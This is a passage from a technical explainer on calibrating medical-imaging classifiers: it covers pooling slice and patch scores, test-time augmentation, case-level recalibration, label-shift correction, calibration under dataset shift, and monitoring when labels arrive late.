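Temperature scaling fails because, for a yes-or-no event, it moves all probabilities either towards 50% or away from it, never across it. Pooling tends to shift scores in one direction, so correcting them takes a method that can shift them back. In the example with 20 slices, the mean was 0.14 for a patient who almost certainly had a bleed. Platt scaling can raise that mean above 0.5, which no temperature can do.

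The exact figures are not very reliable. Only nine test slides were uninfected, so the results for them could easily have been different. The test set has 143 infected slides, but the entire dataset has only 138 infected patients, which suggests that some patients appear in the test set more than once. The row without recalibration also matches the results that the study reports elsewhere for a different rule, the 95th percentile of the pixels. If these scores came from that rule, isotonic regression only matched the Brier score that the plain maximum had without recalibration.

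Platt scaling classified every slide as infected, which is not necessarily a failure. When 94% of slides are infected, the correct probability of infection is above 50% even for a doubtful slide.

### COVID-19: modelling the correlation

A third approach builds the relation between slices into the network. Bridge, Meng and colleagues (2023) did this for chest CT in *Development and external validation of a mixed-effects deep learning model*. They took 20 evenly spaced slices from each scan, so that scan length could not affect the result directly. An image network turned each slice into features. A mixed-effects layer, based on statistical methods for repeated measurements, then combined the features, using one set of parameters for the content of the slices and another for the correlation between them.

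The model, trained on scans from Moscow, reached an AUC of 0.930 on 796 scans from China, which had between 19 and 415 slices. Bridge and colleagues show calibration only as curves. They call these reasonable but say recalibration might still help. Three earlier designs, two of which pool slice features by maximum or mean, were poorly calibrated on the same scans.

This is weak evidence that modelling the correlation improved calibration. One rival model's probabilities all clustered around 0.42, so it had probably failed to train properly. When the researchers removed the correlation part of their own model, its AUC on held-out Moscow scans fell to 0.494, no better than guessing. The reduced version had evidently stopped working, so we can learn little about the effect of modelling correlation by comparing it with the full model.

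### Unit and case calibration compared

Few studies measure calibration for both individual inputs and whole cases. The study of *GaitScreen*, a system that screens for abnormal walking from the forces under a person's feet, is an exception. The system scores single walking trials, and the researchers also averaged each person's scores.

| | ECE (points) | AUC | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
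| Single trials | 3.8 | 0.943 | 83% | 92% |
| Average per person | 17.3 | 0.953 | 95% | 60% |

Averaging improved the ranking slightly but increased the expected calibration error (ECE) more than fourfold. Some of that increase may be due to chance, because there are fewer people than trials and ECE is higher on small samples. The fall in specificity suggests that there was also a real change in the scores. The paper warns against reading the average as a person's calibrated risk.

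*Slide Selection Introduces Sampling-Induced Prediction Uncertainty in Digital Pathology AI* compared predictions from one randomly chosen slide per breast cancer patient with predictions that combine all of a patient's slides. Combining them lowered the Brier score for every network, in one case from 0.280 to 0.174. The paper describes this as better calibration, but combining predictions can lower the Brier score even when it makes calibration worse, as with ensembles, so the result is compatible with the earlier study.

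### Augmented views

Test-time augmentation creates several versions of one image, for example by mirroring or rotating it, and averages the network's probabilities for them. All versions show the same thing and share one label, so this works like an ensemble. Averaging lowers confidence, which improves calibration if the network is overconfident but makes it underconfident if it was already calibrated.

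Medeiros (2026), in *I Can't Believe TTA Is Not Better*, observed both effects with four types of model on three datasets of medical images 28 pixels wide. Averaging over views lowered the ECE of a poorly calibrated network for skin lesions from 19.6 to 3.9 points, but raised that of a well-calibrated network for blood cells from 1.1 to 13.6 points.

Lower confidence was only part of the reason, because accuracy also fell in 11 of 12 combinations of model and dataset, by up to 31.6 points with 50 views. The views looked different from the images the networks had trained on, and averaging does not remove an error that most views share. Larger images should lose less accuracy, since a small rotation changes them less. *Better Aggregation in Test-Time Augmentation* (Shanmugam, Blalock and colleagues, 2020) found that averaging can turn many correct predictions into wrong ones even when overall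 accuracy rises, and proposed learning the weights of the views instead. *Approaching Test Time Augmentation in the Context of Uncertainty Calibration* (2023) fits such weights to improve calibration without changing accuracy.

Underconfidence can become severe when augmentation is combined with training methods that already lower confidence. Ocak and Çatak (2026), in *A Calibrated Deep Learning Framework Integrating Spatial Annotations and Clinical Metadata*, classified bone X-rays with a network trained with focal loss, label smoothing and mixup. In three of five test rounds, they also averaged four views of each image. Accuracy was 96%, but the ECE was 26.5 points, so the average confidence must have been about 70%. In one round, fitting a temperature of 0.313 cut the ECE from 26.7 to 1.8 points.

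A temperature fitted before adding the views may no longer be right. *Pitfalls of In-Domain Uncertainty Estimation and Ensembling in Deep Learning* (2020) gave each member of an ensemble a randomly altered view of every ImageNet photograph. Accuracy improved, but the log loss got worse. Fitting a new temperature solved the problem, as did milder cropping. In many other cases, the views improved calibration without any correction.

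### Overlapping patches

Software often cuts overlapping patches so that a lesion at the edge of one patch lies further inside another. If each patch starts half a patch width after the last one, in both directions, most points lie in four patches. The effect on the case probability depends on the pooling rule. The maximum is the least affected, though more patches mean more chances of a false alarm. The at-least-one formula counts a single suspicious spot up to four times, so a spot that gets 0.3 in each of four patches gives 0.76. The mean gives tissue in the middle of the slide more weight than tissue at the edge, which only one or two patches cover.

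One can map the disease by averaging, at each pixel, the probabilities from all the patches that cover it. These probabilities are all estimates for the same pixel, so their average behaves like an ensemble and may need its own temperature. Combining the pixel probabilities into one probability for the patient is a separate step.

A similar problem arises when the units in a case fall into groups of unequal size. *An Explainable Self‐Supervised Temporal Transformer for Participant‐Level Classification of Depressive Symptoms* analyses short windows of brain-wave recordings made with eyes open and with eyes closed. It averages the windows within each condition, then weights the two conditions equally so that a longer recording does not count for more.

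### Recalibrating on cases

No pooling rule gives reliable case probabilities under all circumstances, but any rule that ranks cases well can be the input to a recalibration function fitted on cases. A sound procedure has five steps:

1. Divide the patients into training, calibration and test groups before doing anything else. All slices, patches and altered copies from one patient go into the same group.
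2. Train the network on the training patients and choose the pooling rule by its log loss or Brier score on cases, after recalibration. Cross-validation within the training group serves for this.
3. Run the complete system on the calibration patients, with the same slice thickness, overlap and views as in later use, and record one pooled score per patient.
4. Fit a recalibration function from these scores to the patients' diagnoses.
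5. Measure calibration on the test patients, with one prediction per patient.

In the example with 1,000 patients, step 4 would replace a maximum of 0.9 with 0.5, the true share of ill patients at that score. It could not separate the ill patients from the false alarms, because both have the same maximum. Separating them requires a better pooled score, such as the mean of the three highest slice scores, or a logistic regression on two or three summaries, which can include the number of slices to correct for scan length.

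The function that converts the pooled score into a probability has to be simple, because each patient supplies only one data point. A calibration group of 300 patients with 100 slices each provides 300 data points, not 30,000. Platt scaling on the log odds of the pooled score is a good default.

Jang and colleagues recalibrated on whole cases. Their network predicts whether a change on a brain scan is a returning tumour or a harmless effect of treatment, and they fitted three recalibration methods to its outputs for 182 patients. Histogram binning had the lowest ECE, at 1.2 points, but its specificity was only 20% and its root mean square error was 0.48. GUESS had an ECE of 3.8 points, a specificity of 95% and a root mean square error of 0.28. The researchers chose GUESS. If they had chosen by ECE alone, they would have picked histogram binning and ended up with a nearly useless system.

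Any change to the pooling, such as a switch to thinner slices or more views, requires recalibrating again. The recalibrated probabilities also depend on how common the disease is among the calibration patients.

### Counting patients

Slices from one patient are alike, so 2,000 slices from 100 patients contain less information than 2,000 slices from different people. If each patient contributes m slices and the correlation between the errors of any two is ρ, the number of independent slices that would be equally informative is

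(number of slices) / (1 + (m − 1) · ρ)

With 100 patients, 20 slices per patient and a correlation of 0.5 between slices from the same patient, the 2,000 slices give as much information as about 190 independent slices. At an accuracy of 90%, the standard error is then 2.2 percentage points, whereas treating the slices as independent would give 0.7. With a correlation of 1, the 2,000 slices give only as much information as 100 independent slices, one per patient.

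One can avoid estimating ρ by drawing patients at random with replacement, keeping all the slices of each patient drawn, and recomputing the measure. Repeating this a thousand times gives a range of values that reflects the real amount of data. Drawing single slices instead gives a range that is too narrow.

A test set with many slices or patches can come from very few patients. The independent test set in *Slice Level Classification of Parathyroid Adenoma Using Arterial Phase CT Images* had only three patients, and the system was right about two of them. Three patients are too few to show whether the system's probabilities are calibrated for other patients, however many slices they supplied.

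## When the data change after calibration

A recalibration function is valid for the population that supplied its calibration set. If 80% of the calibration patients with a certain score were ill, the function turns that score into 0.8. At another hospital, or at the same hospital two years later, a different share of the patients with that score may be ill. In that case 0.8 is wrong, even if the network and the function have not changed.

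When only the class frequencies change, for example because a disease becomes more common, a short formula corrects the probabilities. No general correction exists when the inputs themselves change, as they can with a new scanner.

### When only the class frequencies change

Suppose a calibration set contains 1,000 ill and 1,000 healthy patients, and 80 of the ill and 20 of the healthy get a score of 0.8. The score is calibrated, since 80 of these 100 patients are ill. Now the system moves to a clinic where 5% of patients are ill, so 2,000 patients include 100 ill and 1,900 healthy. If 8% of the ill and 2% of the healthy still get a score of 0.8, 8 ill and 38 healthy patients get it. The probability that a patient with this score is ill is now 8/46, or about 17%.

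The general formula comes from Bayes' rule. Write πₖ for the old frequency of class k and fₖ(x) for how common the features x are within that class. The probability of class k given x is proportional to πₖ · fₖ(x). If the frequency changes to πₖ′ and fₖ stays the same, the new probability is proportional to πₖ′ · fₖ(x), which is the old one multiplied by πₖ′/πₖ. Rescaling the results to sum to 1 gives

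qₖ = pₖ · (πₖ′/πₖ) / Σⱼ pⱼ · (πⱼ′/πⱼ)

In the example, "ill" gets 0.8 × 0.05/0.5 = 0.08 and "healthy" gets 0.2 × 0.95/0.5 = 0.38. Dividing 0.08 by their sum, 0.46, again gives a probability of 0.17 for "ill".

With two classes, the correction shifts every log odds by the same amount, here −2.94. A patient is now more likely ill than healthy only if the old score exceeds 0.95. Temperature scaling can't make this correction, because it never moves a probability across 50%. One can also build the correction into the fit by weighting the calibration cases to match the new frequencies, as Jaeckle and colleagues did for their coeliac system.

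The formula is exact under two conditions. The first is that the inputs within each class keep the same distribution, which *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Prior-Shift Adaptation* (2021) gives as the definition of this kind of change. The paper's example is a classifier that stays in use during a disease outbreak. The condition often fails when a system moves from a hospital to a screening programme, because screening finds earlier and milder disease. If only 4 of the 100 ill patients in the earlier example, rather than 8, reached the score of 0.8, the correct probability would be 4/42, or about 10%.

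The second condition is that the original probabilities are calibrated. With more than two classes, they must be fully calibrated, because the formula uses the probability of every class.

For an ensemble, the correction belongs after averaging and recalibration. Suppose two members give 0.99 and 0.61, and the average of 0.8 is calibrated at a prevalence of 50%. Correcting the average gives 17%. Correcting the members first gives 84% and 8%, which average 46%. (With averaged logits the order makes no difference, because every member's log odds move by the same amount.)

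### Estimating the new frequencies without labels

The new frequencies are often unknown, but the classifier's outputs on new cases contain information about them. The older of two common methods uses the classifier's error rates. Suppose it flags 90% of ill patients and 10% of healthy ones on the calibration data, and then flags 14% of new patients. If π′ is the new prevalence,

0.14 = 0.9π′ + 0.1(1 − π′)

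which gives π′ = 5%. With more classes, the same calculation inverts the confusion matrix, the table of how often the classifier predicts each class for cases of each true class. The estimate needs a fair number of cases. With 1,000 new patients, its standard error is about 1.4 percentage points, so the corrected probability in the example could easily be 13% or 21% instead of 17%.

The other method, which Saerens and colleagues proposed in 2002, finds the frequencies that make the new inputs most likely:

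1. Start with the old frequencies.
2. Correct every new case's probabilities with the formula above, using the current estimate of the new frequencies.
3. Average the corrected probabilities over all new cases, and take the result as the next estimate.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimate stops changing.

Suppose a classifier calibrated at 50% prevalence gives every patient a score of either 0.8 or 0.2. At a prevalence of 5%, 23% of patients get 0.8. The first estimate of prevalence, the plain average of the scores, is 34%. The next two rounds give 24% and 19%, and the estimate eventually settles at the correct 5%.

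In *Beyond Invariance*, Sun (2022) cites evidence that this method works much better than matching averages if the classifier is calibrated. The estimates can become unstable when there are many classes, so Sun adds artificial counts to each class to stabilize them. According to *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026), the method needs a reasonably accurate classifier, and that classifier must be fully calibrated for the method to reach the true frequencies.

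The result also depends on the class frequencies the method starts from. *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation* (2019) proves that on unchanged data the method returns these frequencies only if they equal the classifier's average predicted probabilities. If half of the calibration patients are ill but the average predicted probability of illness is 55%, starting from 50% makes the method estimate a change that hasn't happened. The paper reports poor and even harmful results in such cases. Temperature scaling can leave this mismatch in place, whereas fitting a shift for each class removes it on the calibration set.

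Neither method can distinguish a change in frequency from a change in the inputs. Suppose the prevalence is 5%, but a new scanner raises the share of healthy patients flagged from 10% to 20%. The classifier then flags 23.5% of patients, and the first method estimates the prevalence as 17%. Correcting the probabilities with this estimate would raise them when they should fall.

### Why confidence need not fall with accuracy

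Ordinary training does not ensure that a network becomes less confident when the inputs change and it makes more mistakes. The log loss depends only on the training inputs, so it does not constrain the network's outputs for inputs unlike them.

A small example shows how confidence and accuracy can move in opposite directions. A classifier uses a single feature, which follows a bell curve around +1 in class 1 and around −1 in class 2, with a standard deviation of 1. The classes are equally common, so the correct log odds of class 1 are twice the feature, and the classifier outputs exactly this value. Then noise widens both curves.

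| Standard deviation | Accuracy | Average confidence | Temperature that would restore calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84% | 84% | 1 |
| 2 | 69% | 88% | 4 |
| 3 | 63% | 92% | 9 |

Noise moves more cases to the wrong side of the boundary, which lowers accuracy. It also moves cases further from the boundary on both sides, which raises confidence. The right temperature depends on the amount of noise, so no single temperature works at every noise level. A temperature of 4 would be right for the second row, but on the original data it would give an average confidence of 64% when accuracy is 84%.

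Inputs from classes the network was not trained on cause a different problem. The softmax divides 100% among the trained classes, so a network trained on cats and dogs must divide it between "cat" and "dog" even when the photograph shows a horse. If the "dog" logit is higher by 3, "dog" gets 95%. The network's accuracy on horses is zero, but with two classes no temperature can bring its confidence below 50%.

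### The 2019 benchmark

In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (2019), Ovadia, Nado and colleagues ran the first large comparison of methods under such changes. They corrupted CIFAR-10 and ImageNet photographs in 16 ways, such as blur, noise and fog, each at five intensities. They fitted temperatures on clean images and averaged ten networks in each ensemble, without temperature scaling the average. The table gives the quartiles of the ECE over all corrupted versions of each dataset, in percentage points.

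| Dataset | Method | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Single network | 5.7 | 12.7 | 28.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | Single network, temperature-scaled | 2.2 | 4.9 | 18.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | Ensemble | 3.1 | 3.7 | 11.0 |
| ImageNet | Single network | 5.7 | 10.2 | 16.4 |
| ImageNet | Single network, temperature-scaled | 3.1 | 7.2 | 12.9 |
| ImageNet | Ensemble | 2.2 | 3.2 | 5.3 |

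Temperature scaling worked well on mildly corrupted images and much less well on strongly corrupted ones, though it was still better than leaving the probabilities uncorrected. When Ovadia and colleagues randomly replaced some of the features in a dataset of online advertisements, temperature scaling made calibration worse, raising the median ECE from 9.7 to 11.3 points. Ensembles performed best on most measures, and five members gave most of the benefit. Single networks with twice as many filters did no better than ordinary ones, so the ensembles' advantage did not come from size alone.

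### Benchmarks from 2025 and 2026

Newer networks still have this problem. *Beyond Accuracy* by Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026; not the time-series paper of the same name) tested 16 image networks on four satellite and aerial datasets. The researchers kept the pretrained networks fixed and trained only a final layer for each task. They then added artificial clouds, sensor noise or motion blur at five levels. Average accuracy fell from 84% on clean images to 34% under medium cloud and 15% under the heaviest cloud, and almost every network became overconfident.

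Fitting a temperature on 400 clean images did not help under medium cloud. The average ECE rose from 40.0 to 40.3 points for networks pretrained on satellite or aerial images, and from 24.1 to 25.1 for those pretrained on ordinary photographs. ECE on clean images was also a poor guide for choosing a network, because its rank correlation with ECE under medium cloud was only 0.07.

Five-member ensembles helped a little under medium cloud, but for one network they raised the ECE by 2.7 points under the heaviest cloud. This is a weak test of deep ensembles, because the five members shared one pretrained network and differed only in the final layer. Replacing that layer with a Gaussian process, a model that represents uncertainty about the function it learns, roughly halved the ECE under heavy cloud but tripled it on clean images, from 3.6 to 10.8 points.

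Ensembles did better when the changes were real. *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) used eight tasks in which the test images came from, for example, different scanners, hospitals or countries. Ensembles of three models were better calibrated on the changed data than single models, whatever the recalibration method. Averaging first and scaling afterwards tended to be better on unchanged data but, unexpectedly, scaling each member before averaging was better on changed data.

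### Corrupted images and underconfident ensembles

Rahaman and Thiery seem to contradict the view that ensembles stay best calibrated when the data change. They reused their CIFAR-10 set-up, with mixup and 1,000 training images, and added Gaussian noise to the test images.

| Predictions | Accuracy | ECE | Log loss | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single networks | 59.4% | 6.57 | 1.237 | 0.549 |
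| Plain average | 64.6% | 15.13 | 1.145 | 0.511 |
| Average, then one temperature | 64.6% | 1.65 | 1.059 | 0.480 |

The plain ensemble had more than twice the calibration error of its members, and a single temperature removed almost all of that error. The validation images in these experiments came from unused parts of the ordinary training set, so the temperature was probably fitted on clean images, although the paper does not say so for this test. If so, a temperature fitted on clean images also worked on noisy ones, which is the opposite of what happened under cloud.

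The direction of the error explains the difference. The single networks' average confidence was at most 59.4 + 6.6 = 66%, and the ensemble's cannot be higher. The ensemble's accuracy was 64.6%, so its large error must be mostly underconfidence. The noise was also fairly mild. On clean images, the ensemble had an accuracy of 70.7% and an ECE of 13.9 points. If nearly all of the error was underconfidence both times, noise lowered accuracy by 6 points and confidence by about 7, so the ensemble needed about as much sharpening as on clean images. This result covers one kind of noise on one dataset and does not show that temperatures fitted on clean images carry over in general.

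A change in the inputs usually raises confidence relative to accuracy, whereas averaging lowers it. Suppose the members are calibrated on the original data, a change makes them overconfident by 15 points, and averaging always lowers confidence relative to accuracy by 10 points. The average is then underconfident by 10 points on the original data and overconfident by 5 points after the change.

| Procedure | Original data | Changed data |
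|---|---|---|
| One scaled network | 0 | 15 |
| Scale each member, then average | −10 | 5 |
| Average, then scale | 0 | 15 |

Scaling the members before averaging leaves the ensemble underconfident, which offsets the overconfidence caused by the change in the data. Scaling after averaging removes this underconfidence. This would explain the trade-off that Roschewitz and colleagues found. It also fits the CIFAR-10 results of Ovadia and colleagues, where the scaled single network had the lower ECE under mild corruption and the ensemble had the lower ECE under strong corruption.

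The same reasoning applies to single networks. Hekler and colleagues found that the recent image networks they tested, which were underconfident on ordinary photographs, became better calibrated as corruption increased. Recalibrating on clean images removed the underconfidence that had offset the effect of corruption. For the network EVA, temperature scaling raised the ECE by 1.8 points at the second-highest level of corruption and by 3.4 points at the highest.

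One can also lower a model's confidence deliberately before the data change. Roschewitz and colleagues added unrelated photographs of textures to the calibration set, about one for every ten real images, and gave each equal target probabilities for all classes. This raises the fitted temperature, which lowers confidence. It improved the calibration of single models on changed data but often worsened it on the original data. For ensembles, it often worsened calibration on both. Averaging already lowers an ensemble's confidence, so this method may lower it too far.

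A given amount of underconfidence offsets the overconfidence caused by only one size of change in the data. If the new cases will resemble the calibration cases, averaging the members first and scaling afterwards is better. Scaling the members first is safer if a large change is likely and new labels are unlikely, but the average will be underconfident until the change occurs.

### Checking calibration when labels arrive late

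When labels arrive weeks or months later, the simplest check is to compare the number of events with the sum of the predicted probabilities. If the cases are independent and their probabilities pᵢ are calibrated, the number of events has mean Σpᵢ and variance Σpᵢ(1 − pᵢ). For 1,000 patients who each have a predicted risk of 5%, the expected number is 50, with a standard deviation of about 7. Observing 70 events would be strong evidence that the predictions are too low. A reliability diagram can then show which ranges of predicted probability are miscalibrated.

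The labels that arrive first may not be typical, for instance if a laboratory confirms positive cases quickly while negative ones stay open for months. It is safer to wait until nearly all cases from a given month have labels. If most cases never get a label, experts can label a sample, which must be random because the cases that doctors choose to follow up are usually the ones that looked suspicious. With 200 cases and an accuracy of 90%, the standard error of the measured accuracy is 2.1 points, small enough to reveal a large drop in accuracy but not a slight one. Frequent testing also produces false alarms, two or three a year for a weekly test at the 5% level even if nothing changes.

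### Monitoring without labels

Without labels, one can still compare the average probability, the share of cases flagged and the spread of the scores with their values on the calibration set. A sudden difference is a reason to investigate, but it doesn't identify the cause, as the example with the new scanner shows. Average confidence also can't replace measured accuracy. In the example with the widening bell curves, confidence rose by 4 points while accuracy fell by 15.

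Sending the least confident cases to a human is also unreliable after the data change. Lehmann and colleagues measured how much accuracy improved when they set aside the least confident 10% of images. The gain shrank towards zero as the corruption increased, because many wrong predictions were confident.

They suggest looking for change in the network's internal features instead, for example by measuring how far a new image lies from its nearest neighbours in the training set. But a small change in features does not guarantee that the predictions are still good. In their own results, the features of networks pretrained on satellite or aerial images changed less under corruption than those of the other networks, yet these networks lost just as much information about the task.

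An ensemble's uncertainty is another signal that the data have changed. In a test on news articles, Ovadia and colleagues found that only ensembles were consistently more uncertain on unfamiliar topics than on familiar ones. Rahaman and Thiery report that temperature scaling an ensemble widened the gap in typical uncertainty between familiar and unfamiliar images from 0.36 to 0.52. But changing the temperature can widen such a gap without separating individual images any better, and any alarm threshold based on uncertainty then needs to be reset.

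No method that uses only a network's inputs and outputs can detect every loss of calibration. If doctors adopt a stricter definition of a disease, the scans and scores stay the same, but the share of positive cases at each score falls. It therefore helps to record changes in equipment, software, referral rules and diagnostic criteria, and to collect fresh labels after each one. If only the class frequencies have changed, a two-class system needs just one new number, the shift in log odds, and a few hundred labelled cases are often enough to estimate it. A new scanner may require refitting the whole recalibration function, or retraining the network if it no longer ranks cases well.
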